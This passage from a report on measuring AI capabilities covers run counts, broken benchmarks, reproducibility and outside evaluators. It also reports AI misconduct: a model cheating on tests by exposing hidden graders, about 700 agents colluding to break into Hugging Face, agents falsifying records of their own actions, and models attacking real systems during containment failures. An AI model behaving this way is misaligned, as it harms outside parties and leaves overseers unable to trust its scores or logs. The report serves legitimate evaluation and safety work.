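| Number of cities at turn 100 | −0.12 | Can't be estimated |
| Number of cities at the end | −0.17 | Can't be estimated |

A true share can't be negative, but its estimate falls below zero when the models' averages are closer together than luck alone would usually make them. The estimates for final scores and most economic measures were near or below zero, so the 19 games provide almost no evidence about which model runs the best economy.

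The value for exploration was the best of 13 measures, and the best of 13 will often look good by chance. Its *p*-value of 0.0065 rises to about 0.08 after a simple correction for trying 13 measures. One of the four models had only one game. Andrews and colleagues call the result exploratory, and a new set of games would be needed to confirm it.

A measure that reliably separates models would also have to predict performance on a harmful task before a developer could use it in a trigger.

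Mustahsan and colleagues use the same statistic, the intraclass correlation, to compare tasks instead of models. A high value then means that a model consistently succeeds at some tasks and fails at others. GPT-4o's value was only 0.30 on the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires tools and several steps, so about 70% of the variation came from repeating the same questions. GPT-5's value was 0.63. To interpret an intraclass correlation in a report, readers need to know whether it compares tasks or models.

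### Thousands of steps but only one run

The thousands of tool calls in a single game of CivBench are not independent samples, because they all share the same map, the same rivals and the consequences of the same early decisions. If the model founds its capital in a poor place, every later measure of its economy will suffer. One game can therefore give a very precise picture of how the model played that game, but hardly any idea of how it plays in general.

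Statisticians estimate the loss with a simple formula. If *m* observations come from one run and any two of them have a correlation of *c*, they are worth this many independent observations:

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *c*)

If a game has 3,000 steps and the correlation *c* between steps is only 0.05, the effective number of independent steps is about 20. Doubling the length of the game would add almost nothing, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*c*.

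Andrews and colleagues calculated CivBench's error bars for how faithfully models carried out their plans by resampling 142 plans as if each were independent. They note that this ignores the dependence between plans from the same game. The plans came from 13 games, about 11 per game. If plans from the same game had a correlation of 0.2, the 142 plans would be equivalent to about 48 independent ones, and the error bars should be about 1.7 times as wide.

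The safest remedy is to calculate one figure per run and treat the run as the unit of analysis. *Alignment in Time* (2026), a study of agents on multi-turn tasks, does this by combining the episodes within each run before calculating its statistics. Data from the thousands of steps within a run can still help explain why it failed, but they don't reduce the number of runs a developer needs.

### Success on average, every time or at least once

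A "success rate" in a threshold could refer to any of three quantities. The table shows how much they can differ for a model that succeeds in 60% of independent attempts.

| Quantity | Value over five attempts | Threat it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | Harm that grows with the number of successes, such as mass fraud, or automated research in which useful projects add up |
| Success in every attempt | 8% | A plan that a single failure would expose, such as a model hiding its activity from repeated checks |
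| At least one success | 99% | An attacker who can retry cheaply and needs to get in only once |

The chance of at least one success rises quickly with repeated attempts, even for weak models. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, its chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A developer that reported a 5% success rate as reassuring would badly underestimate the risk from an attacker who can make 50 attempts.

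This makes it expensive to rule out success by a persistent attacker. Suppose the developer wants to show that the chance of any success in 50 attempts is below 10%. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.2%, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 1,420 runs with no successes. At $85 a run, the price of a full-length attempt at The Last Ones with Claude Opus, those runs would cost about $120,000.

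These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is often too pessimistic. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the model DeepSWE-preview fixed 34.4% of software faults on a single attempt. With that chance on every fault, it would have fixed 88% at least once in five attempts and fewer than 1% in all five. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. As with GPT-5 on METR's tasks, some faults were easy for the model and others were too hard.

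An attacker with one target may face the same limit. If the target has a defence that the model can't get past, all 50 attempts will fail. But an attacker who can choose among 50 companies gets attempts that are closer to independent, and only needs one company to be vulnerable. A developer that sets a threshold on repeated attempts should therefore state how many targets the attacker has, as well as how many attempts.

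### Getting more information from each run

Since long runs are expensive, testers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. The simplest is to give partial credit for the steps a model completes, as on The Last Ones. AISI plots the average number of steps completed with the highest and lowest across all runs, so readers can see an exceptional run that the average would hide.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives partial credit and runs each model three times on each of 396 tasks. Three runs give little information about any one task, since a model with a 50% chance of success would pass all three or fail all three a quarter of the time. Across hundreds of tasks, though, they can show how consistent a model is.

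Testers can also split a long task into stages and start runs from saved positions. Suppose an attack has three stages and the model has about a 21.5% chance of passing each, so it completes the whole attack about 1% of the time. In 300 full attempts, a tester would expect three successes. Running each stage 30 times and multiplying the three success rates would give an estimate about as precise from only 90 shorter runs.

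However, a saved position may be better than the one the model would have created for itself. A model that starts the third stage with tidy notes and the right passwords has avoided the problems of a long run, such as forgotten details and early mistakes. The tester should therefore save positions from the model's own runs where possible, and still run some complete attempts to check that the estimate from multiplying the stage success rates is about right.

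When a test has many tasks, adding tasks is usually better than adding repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with a budget of 400 runs, in which results vary much more between tasks than between repeats of the same task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

Adding tasks also makes it possible to generalise. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards agency, distinguished a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of that population. The same is true of cyber ranges. A thousand runs on The Last Ones would give a very precise success rate for that network but leave a developer almost as unsure about other networks. For a threshold that covers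 "reasonably well-defended targets", ten runs on each of ten networks would be far more useful than 100 on one.

### Comparing models on the same starting positions

If one model gets easy maps and the other gets hard ones, the difference in their scores will partly reflect the maps. Testers can prevent this by giving both models the same starting positions or random seeds and comparing the results pair by pair.

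For pass-or-fail results, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which one model succeeded and the other failed. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of such pairs that each model won, the test statistic is:

(|*a* − *b*| − 1)² / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose two models play the same 40 positions. Both succeed or both fail on 20, the first model alone succeeds on 15, and the second alone on 5. McNemar's statistic, with the continuity correction, is 81/20, or 4.05, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Pairing helps most when the starting position largely determines the result, so it helps less in a game like Civilization, where two games from the same position can soon diverge.

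Even paired comparisons can need many runs. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured how scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, changed after models revised their own harnesses. The changes varied so much between 27 separate series of revisions that detecting an average gain of 10 points would take about 14 series, and detecting a gain of 3 points would take about 126. Repeating the games with the same harnesses might not help much, because most of the variation could come from the revisions. Before adding runs, a tester needs to find out which part of the experiment causes the most variation, so that the extra runs repeat that part.

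### Combining evidence across tests

A developer may have only a few runs on each of several related tests. For such cases, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes hierarchical models, which estimate each test's success rate partly from its own results and partly from those of the other tests. The method, developed at AISI, is designed for fewer than 20 results per test.

As a simplified example, suppose a model has succeeded about half the time on several similar networks, then fails all three runs on a new one. Its raw success rate on the new network is 0%, but if the tester gives the earlier evidence the same weight as ten runs, the combined estimate is 5 successes in 13, or 38%. Three failures aren't enough to show that the new network is much harder.

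The method depends on the tests being similar. If the new network has active defenders and the others don't, the estimate of 38% is too high. The tester also has to choose starting assumptions, and a developer could choose convenient ones. Luettgau and colleagues reply that the tester must state these assumptions openly so others can challenge them.

They also criticise single-score thresholds. If the threshold is 25% correct, it makes little sense to treat a model that scores 24.9% as harmless and one that scores 25.1% as dangerous when the measurement is far less precise than that. They want decision rules based on probability, such as a promise to act unless the developer is at least 95% confident that the true rate is below 25%. Under such a rule, a developer that runs too few tests has to add safeguards, which gives it a reason to run more.

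### Deciding in advance when to stop

All the calculations above assume that the results didn't influence the number of runs. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 10%, and the developer plans to declare it safe if it fails ten runs in a row. The model has a 35% chance of being declared safe. If the developer responds to any success by finding a reason to discard the batch and run ten more, up to three batches in all, that chance rises to 72%.

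Testers can stop early if their method allows for it. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) cites two such methods. Sequential tests set limits in advance for stopping in either direction, and confidence sequences give ranges that remain valid however often the tester looks at the results. Both usually give wider ranges than an ordinary interval after the same number of runs.

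A developer that wants to rule out a 5% success rate can stop at the first success or after 59 failures, whichever comes first. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 59 runs only about 5% of the time, while a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would fail them all 94% of the time. The rule also saves money on capable models, because one that succeeds in 30% of its runs would end the test after three or four runs on average.

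## Checking that the score is real and the test is contained

Calculations of how many runs a test needs assume that the tester has scored each run correctly. If a grader rejects good work, or a model has copied its answers, extra runs only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. Evaluators therefore check for several faults before trusting a score.

| Possible fault | Sign of it | Check | Effect on the score |
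|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rejects good work | Strong models keep failing one task in the same way | Submit a correct solution written differently from the official one | Too low |
| The grader accepts bad work | An expert finds a passing answer incomplete | Submit deliberately incomplete work | Too high |
| The model saw the answers in training | It uses details that the task doesn't mention | Ask it to recall the task from a small hint, or write new tasks | Too high |
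| The model exploited the scoring | It passes suspiciously fast, or looks for the grader's files | Read the traces of successful runs | Too high |
| The run failed for an irrelevant reason | A crash, a timeout or a blocked web page | Read the traces of failed runs, and try to reproduce a known score | Too low |

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol used its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

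The estimate depends on how METR counts these runs. Suppose a model makes 60 attempts at long tasks, of which it honestly completes 15, honestly fails 15 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those runs, and 75% if cheating counts as success. For Sol, the choice changed the horizon by a factor of more than 20:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion for a threshold of 40 hours |
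|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not reached, though the interval extends to the threshold |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | More likely reached than not, but the interval allows either |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Reached |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. So a developer could have used the same runs to describe Sol as either an ordinary model or one far ahead of its rivals.

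Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants honest work, but it can underestimate a model that could have done the task properly and cheated only because that was quicker. Counting cheating as success can overestimate the model, because stealing an answer doesn't show that it can do weeks of engineering. That choice also produces a figure far beyond the 16 hours that METR's tasks could measure reliably.

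Discarding the runs in which a model cheated could make it look better than it is, because it may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion seems reasonable, but a trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump in ability, which a threshold test is partly meant to detect.

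A safety margin would have made the dispute matter less. If the trigger had been set at 5 or 10 hours, as in the earlier example of a 40-hour danger level, the developer would have had to act even on the lowest of METR's three estimates.

A developer without such a margin should fix the exploitable tasks and run them again. Until then, it can't use the lowest estimate to rule out a capability unless it can show that the model would have failed without cheating. Clearer rules may also help, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If the threshold concerns hacking, the cheating may itself be evidence of the capability, so the evaluator should report it separately.

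### Wrong keys and remembered answers

Fixed sets of tasks have similar problems, even when a model has little opportunity to cheat. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, even though they have definite answers and should be easy to grade.

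Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version, released on 12 June. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing another 12. If every error had caused the grader to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58%, and a developer would have been badly wrong to treat a score of 55% as evidence of limited ability.

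Software tasks are harder to grade because a bug can often be fixed in several ways. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

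In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, in one case a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, which left almost no room to measure further progress.

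Some models did solve faulty tasks, apparently because they had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about 6 percentage points to its score on the full set. In one of these tasks, the tests required a setting that the task didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes. Evaluators call this contamination, meaning that test material has got into the training data.

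To see how widespread training-data contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task for at least some tasks. OpenAI recommends putting published tests behind passwords and marking them with unique strings of text that let developers filter them out of training data.

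OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that test as well. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed. The AI-assisted review classed 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) as broken, and the engineers classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

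The top score of 80.3% must include passes on some broken tasks. If 27.4% to 34.1% of tasks were broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only 65.9% to 72.6%, so at least 8 to 14 percentage points came from broken ones. Some of those passes may have been deserved, since a good solution can happen to satisfy an unreasonable test. But for 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the AI-assisted figure, the engineers most often chose weak tests as the main fault, and weak tests can accept incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

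Irrelevant failures are easier to fix, provided someone looks for them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, found faults in its testing software during its first large runs of SWE-bench Pro. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS says it checked its set-up by reproducing OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.4, and reports its hardware in case that affected scores. Reproducing a known result can't reveal faults in the tasks, because both testers would have used the same ones.

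### Reading traces by the million

Most of these checks depend on traces, and a single long run can produce millions of tokens, so evaluators review the traces in stages. A simple search picks out traces with some warning sign, a language model reads those, and people study the ones that seem most serious.

Searches of transcripts can miss serious incidents, as Anthropic found when it looked for runs in which its models had reached the real internet by mistake. AI agents first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which a model had broken into real systems. But the search had overlooked a set of transcripts, and in August 2026 Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts.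 This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but the sample is small. By the same reasoning as for a model that fails every run, the search's detection rate could still be as low as 47%. Anthropic also knew about the four cases before it began the wider search.

People could read a random sample of the transcripts that the search did not flag, but that would mainly find common problems. If they read 300 and found nothing, as many as 1% of the other 472 million, or more than 4 million transcripts, could still contain a problem.

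The model that reads the traces can also make mistakes. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. A new monitor that Anthropic later tested on that transcript accepted this claim and raised no alarm.

Anthropic initially said that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' written reasoning alone. To test the explanation, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through the run and gave it different evidence about whether the targets were real. Stronger hints that they were real made little difference to its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Evaluators can use this method to check whether the reason a model gives for an action affects what it does.

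Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR researchers and the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had an even harder reading task when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes how they examined about 1,300 transcripts in six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, used about $400,000 worth of computing, and received well over a thousand pages of analysis.

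The agents made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Sol had also taken part in the break-in, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it misled them. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have read that much material in six days.

The records were also unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified records of some of their own actions. The cases the researchers found were small and obvious experiments, but better forgeries would have been harder to spot. To check for missing records, the researchers took 100 random messages between agents and tried to find the action that sent each one. They estimated from this that their transcripts covered just over 90% of the relevant activity.

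Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing traces so that more people can look for problems. That would help with ordinary tests, but a trace of a successful cyberattack may be too dangerous to publish.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in began with a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives a model a software flaw that it must exploit to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards on its released products to find out what its models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

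Some agents that were stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked. The agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

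Faulty tasks contributed to the attack. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden code by cheating, but they kept looking for a way to deceive the grader because they had read that it would also check how they got the code. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the attack did not improve their scores.

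The incident also makes ability harder to measure. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of what the group did, however long it ran. Testing agents in isolation may therefore understate what an attacker could do with hundreds of them working together. Once agents share discoveries, their runs are no longer independent, so a thousand runs may provide little more information about a success rate than one.

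OpenAI wasn't monitoring these tests, but it estimates that its current software for checking models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident. One internal team had seen a warning sign in late May, when it noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was.

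OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and restarted its largest paused run on 28 August. For the most severe alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

Anthropic's four incidents had a simpler cause. An outside company that built the tests had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, while the instructions said the models had no access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.

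Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Before resuming cyber evaluations, it added software that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that every task can be solved. Instructions should forbid the model to use the internet rather than state that there is no internet, because that statement may turn out to be false.

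Anthropic also tested whether training on exploitable tasks makes models more likely to attack outside systems. It trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its environment and attack other companies. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. This suggests that repairing faulty tasks can make models safer as well as scores more accurate, though the attacks were only simulated.

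### What isolation costs

The safest cyber test has no connection to the outside world, and Anthropic now makes this the default. Isolation also makes the score more reliable in one way, because the model can't look up the answer online. But real attackers can search for information, download tools and study their target's public website. A sealed test removes these advantages, so failing it is weaker evidence that a model would fail in a real attack.

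A tester can recover some of the realism by copying useful software and documents into the sealed environment, but has to guess what the model will need, and a capable model may find a use for something nobody thought to include. A very realistic simulation can also confuse the model if the seal fails. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one.

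Allowing internet access makes the test more realistic but means the tester has to rely on monitoring. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 access in a cyber test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that AISI found no harm from these actions. Anthropic now decides on access case by case, based on whether it and the outside tester can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

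Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security may not be enough as agents become more capable. Developers can also try to change how the model behaves during the test. When OpenAI added ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness to ExploitGym, attempts to compromise its infrastructure fell, with the largest drop more than 100-fold. A developer could use similar instructions in a threshold test, but would need to check that they don't also make the model worse at the permitted task.

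Monitoring also affects the score. If the monitor stops a run because the model is trying to escape, the tester doesn't know whether the model would have completed the task legitimately. Counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, and discarding it may remove the hardest tasks from the results, as happened with METR's measurement of Sol. The developer should therefore decide before testing how to count stopped runs, and report how many there were.

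## Making the result reproducible and having it checked from outside

Even after a developer has repaired its tasks and read its traces, it is still evaluating its own work, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Outsiders can check that result by recomputing the score from the saved traces, running the same test again, or seeing whether a different test leads to the same conclusion.

### Which check a release decision needs

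Suppose a developer reports that its model failed 59 runs in a row on a cyber range, which would put the success rate below about 5%. An outsider with the traces can confirm that each run failed and that none stopped because a server crashed. People who disagree with a scoring rule can also apply their own. METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which differed more than 20-fold, all came from the same runs. But outsiders couldn't tell from the traces if the developer had made 80 runs and released only 59.

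Rerunning the test could expose that kind of selection, as well as a lucky result or help that the developer forgot to mention. But it would also repeat any fault in the test. If the model failed because the harness deleted the model's notes, a faithful copy of the test will delete them too. A team that builds its own range and harness is much less likely to repeat that mistake.

A success needs less checking than a failure. If the traces show that a model stole data from a defended network without help, the developer has to assume the model could do it again, even if a second team doesn't get the same result. But one hidden weakness in the test could explain every failure, so a developer that wants to rule a capability out should have a second test, designed by a different team, before relying on the result. Exact reruns are most useful for comparing models over time and for finding out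 why two teams disagree.

The names for these checks vary. Kapoor and colleagues use "replicability" to mean checking an analysis against published traces, while many scientists use it to mean repeating an experiment.

### What a second team would need

To rerun a long test, another team needs a record of everything that could change the result.

| What to fix and report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
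| Model version, settings and dates of access | Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview finished the same cyber range in three and six of ten runs |
| Harness | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness on ARC-AGI-3 and 99.9% with another |
| Instructions, word for word | Advice can supply a plan that the model would otherwise have to devise |
| Starting position and random seeds | Some maps and networks are easier than others |
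| Version of the game or software | An update can change the rules or the computer opponents |
| Budget of tokens, time and turns | No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens |
| Human interventions | Readers can't otherwise tell what the model did alone |
| Rules for scoring and excluding runs | A rule about cheating can decide whether a model reaches a threshold |

CivBench, the test built on Civilization VI, is well documented. Andrews and colleagues fixed the map and game seeds, and recorded the version of the game, its expansions, the harness and the playbook. The playbook's version matters because earlier versions contained instructions to act at set moments, while the version used in the reported games contained only advice to do so. The researchers also released the logs and the scripts that calculate their results.

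Anyone can recompute the published measures for all 23 games without owning Civilization VI. A sceptic could also have a different language model judge whether the players carried out their plans.

Playing new games is harder. Each team has to buy the same version of the game with the same expansions. Games diverge even from the same seeds, so a second team could only compare averages over many games. Even that would be a weak check, because the original models won three of 23 games, and a second team's models could win anywhere from none to eight of 23 without a statistically significant difference.

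Most of the models in CivBench run on their developers' servers, so outsiders can't test a version again once its developer withdraws it. Kimi K2.5 is an exception because anyone can download and keep its weights, but it played only one of the accepted games. For a threshold evaluation, the developer should keep the exact versions it tested, including any without refusals, and let outside evaluators run them later.

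### Six rules for reporting tests that nobody can repeat

Some long tests take place in the real world, where nobody can restore the starting conditions. Apple won't review the same app twice as if it had never seen it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask testers to report enough for others to judge what happened. They surveyed earlier open-world evaluations and found that almost every one lacked something important, such as public logs or a clear statement of what it measured. They make six recommendations:

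1. **State what the test measures and what a success would show.** In one experiment, Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, for about $20,000. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a compiler well below professional standards. Both had a point, because nobody had made clear which of the two the test was about.
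2. **Record when, why and how people stepped in.** Testers may clear obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability in question, but deciding which obstacles those are takes judgement. Kapoor and colleagues counted a crash in their own harness as one, and they flagged this choice for readers.
3. **Analyse the traces and publish them.** This doesn't make the run repeatable, but outsiders can check the claims.
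4. **Monitor the run as it happens.** In a project called AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A second agent watching the first could catch such behaviour sooner than a later review.
5. **Do a dry run first.** Kapoor and colleagues did two before their App Store experiment and fixed several faults. They stopped both before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.
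6. **Report the cost with the result.** Models often do better with a larger budget, so readers need to know whether more money would probably have helped.

These rules suit a demonstration that a model can do something. A developer that wants to rule a capability out should also report the trigger it set beforehand and every run it made, including those it excluded.

### When the measure changes and the model does not

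Old results can change when testers improve their methods. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes. On the larger set that METR introduced in January 2026, it was 320 minutes. In March, METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would put Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes.

If a developer had promised to add safeguards at five hours (300 minutes), Opus 4.5 would have been below the trigger in December, above it in January and possibly below it again in March, without any change to the model.

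A 20% cut is small compared with METR's twofold margin of error. If horizons double every four months, it equals between five and six weeks of progress. But a fixed threshold in a framework makes no allowance for such a small change, so the developer would have to decide whether to remove safeguards it had added in January.

The right response depends on how the developer chose the threshold. If it thinks a model becomes dangerous when it can do 40 hours of skilled work, METR's correction gives a better estimate of the same quantity, so the developer should keep the threshold and accept the new result. But it may have picked 400 minutes because that was 25% above Opus 4.5's score of 320. If that score falls to 256, the threshold should fall in proportion, to 320. Otherwise, models could improve more than intended before the developer acted.

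In both cases, the framework should name the version of the test. The developer should also promise in advance to apply every revision, whether it raises or lowers the scores of the developer's models, so that the developer can't adopt only the convenient ones. If a revision lowers a score, the developer could review the safeguards rather than automatically remove them.

Old records make such revisions easier. A tester can correct a calculation from saved results alone, but needs access to the old models to score them on new tasks.

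### Publishing a test or keeping it secret

Outsiders can find faults in a test only if they can see it. OpenAI audited two public software benchmarks and found hundreds of broken tasks. If those tasks had been secret, developers might still trust the scores.

Publication also lets developers train on the test, deliberately or not, and Kapoor and colleagues note that even close paraphrases of test questions leak into training data. Some software for running tests, such as the Harbor platform, is also used to train models. A model exposed to descriptions of a test may also recognise it. Kapoor and colleagues expect future agents to come across descriptions of their published experiments, which is one reason they told their agent it was being evaluated.

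They argue that telling the agent it is being tested does little harm in a test of capability, because a success is real whether or not the agent knew about the test. That is right for successes, but a model that recognizes the test may fail deliberately, which is a problem for anyone trying to rule a capability out.

Fixed seeds create the same conflict on a smaller scale, because they let another team start from the same position but also let a developer practise on that exact map. Such practice may have helped the agents that Jin and colleagues tested repeatedly on a single map. A tester could publish a few maps for practice and checking, then use unpublished maps of similar difficulty for the score that counts. If a model does much better on the published maps, it has probably learned those maps more than the game.

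Developers have another reason to keep tests of dangerous capabilities secret, because a detailed biology test could itself help someone make a weapon. The developer could have a few trusted outsiders check the questions and the answer key. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Once the test is out of use and safe to release, anyone could use the fingerprint to check that the developer had not changed the test after seeing the results. The fingerprint wouldn't show that the test was any good, so the outside inspection would still matter.

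### Government testers and METR

Two government bodies do much of the outside testing. AISI, the British institute that created The Last Ones, builds its own cyber ranges, so it does more than repeat a developer's tests. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST, the standards agency. In August 2024, NIST announced voluntary agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release.

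METR's access has grown quickly. For a 2025 pilot review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key staff. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

This kind of access lets METR check claims that the public can't. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and a survey of how staff used its models. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Readers could therefore consult METR's review of the conclusion but could not recompute the results behind it.

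### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI made the same commitment soon afterwards. Embedded evaluators can see models during training and question the staff who build them. They may also be able to see runs that a developer left out of its report, which someone checking only the released traces would miss.

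On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this work.

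Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the pledges might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings didn't influence decisions. Apollo, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, proposed that evaluators try to prove or disprove specific safety claims and publish the outcome. This would suit capability thresholds well. An evaluator can directly test a claim that a criminal with $100,000 couldn't use a model to break into a defended network, but can do little with a claim that the model is "safe enough".

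The right to publish was a sticking point. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries a Reuters report, describes the terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October. There are three levels of access:

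| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | Not stated |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

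Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. For similar reasons, even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see the team's work. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

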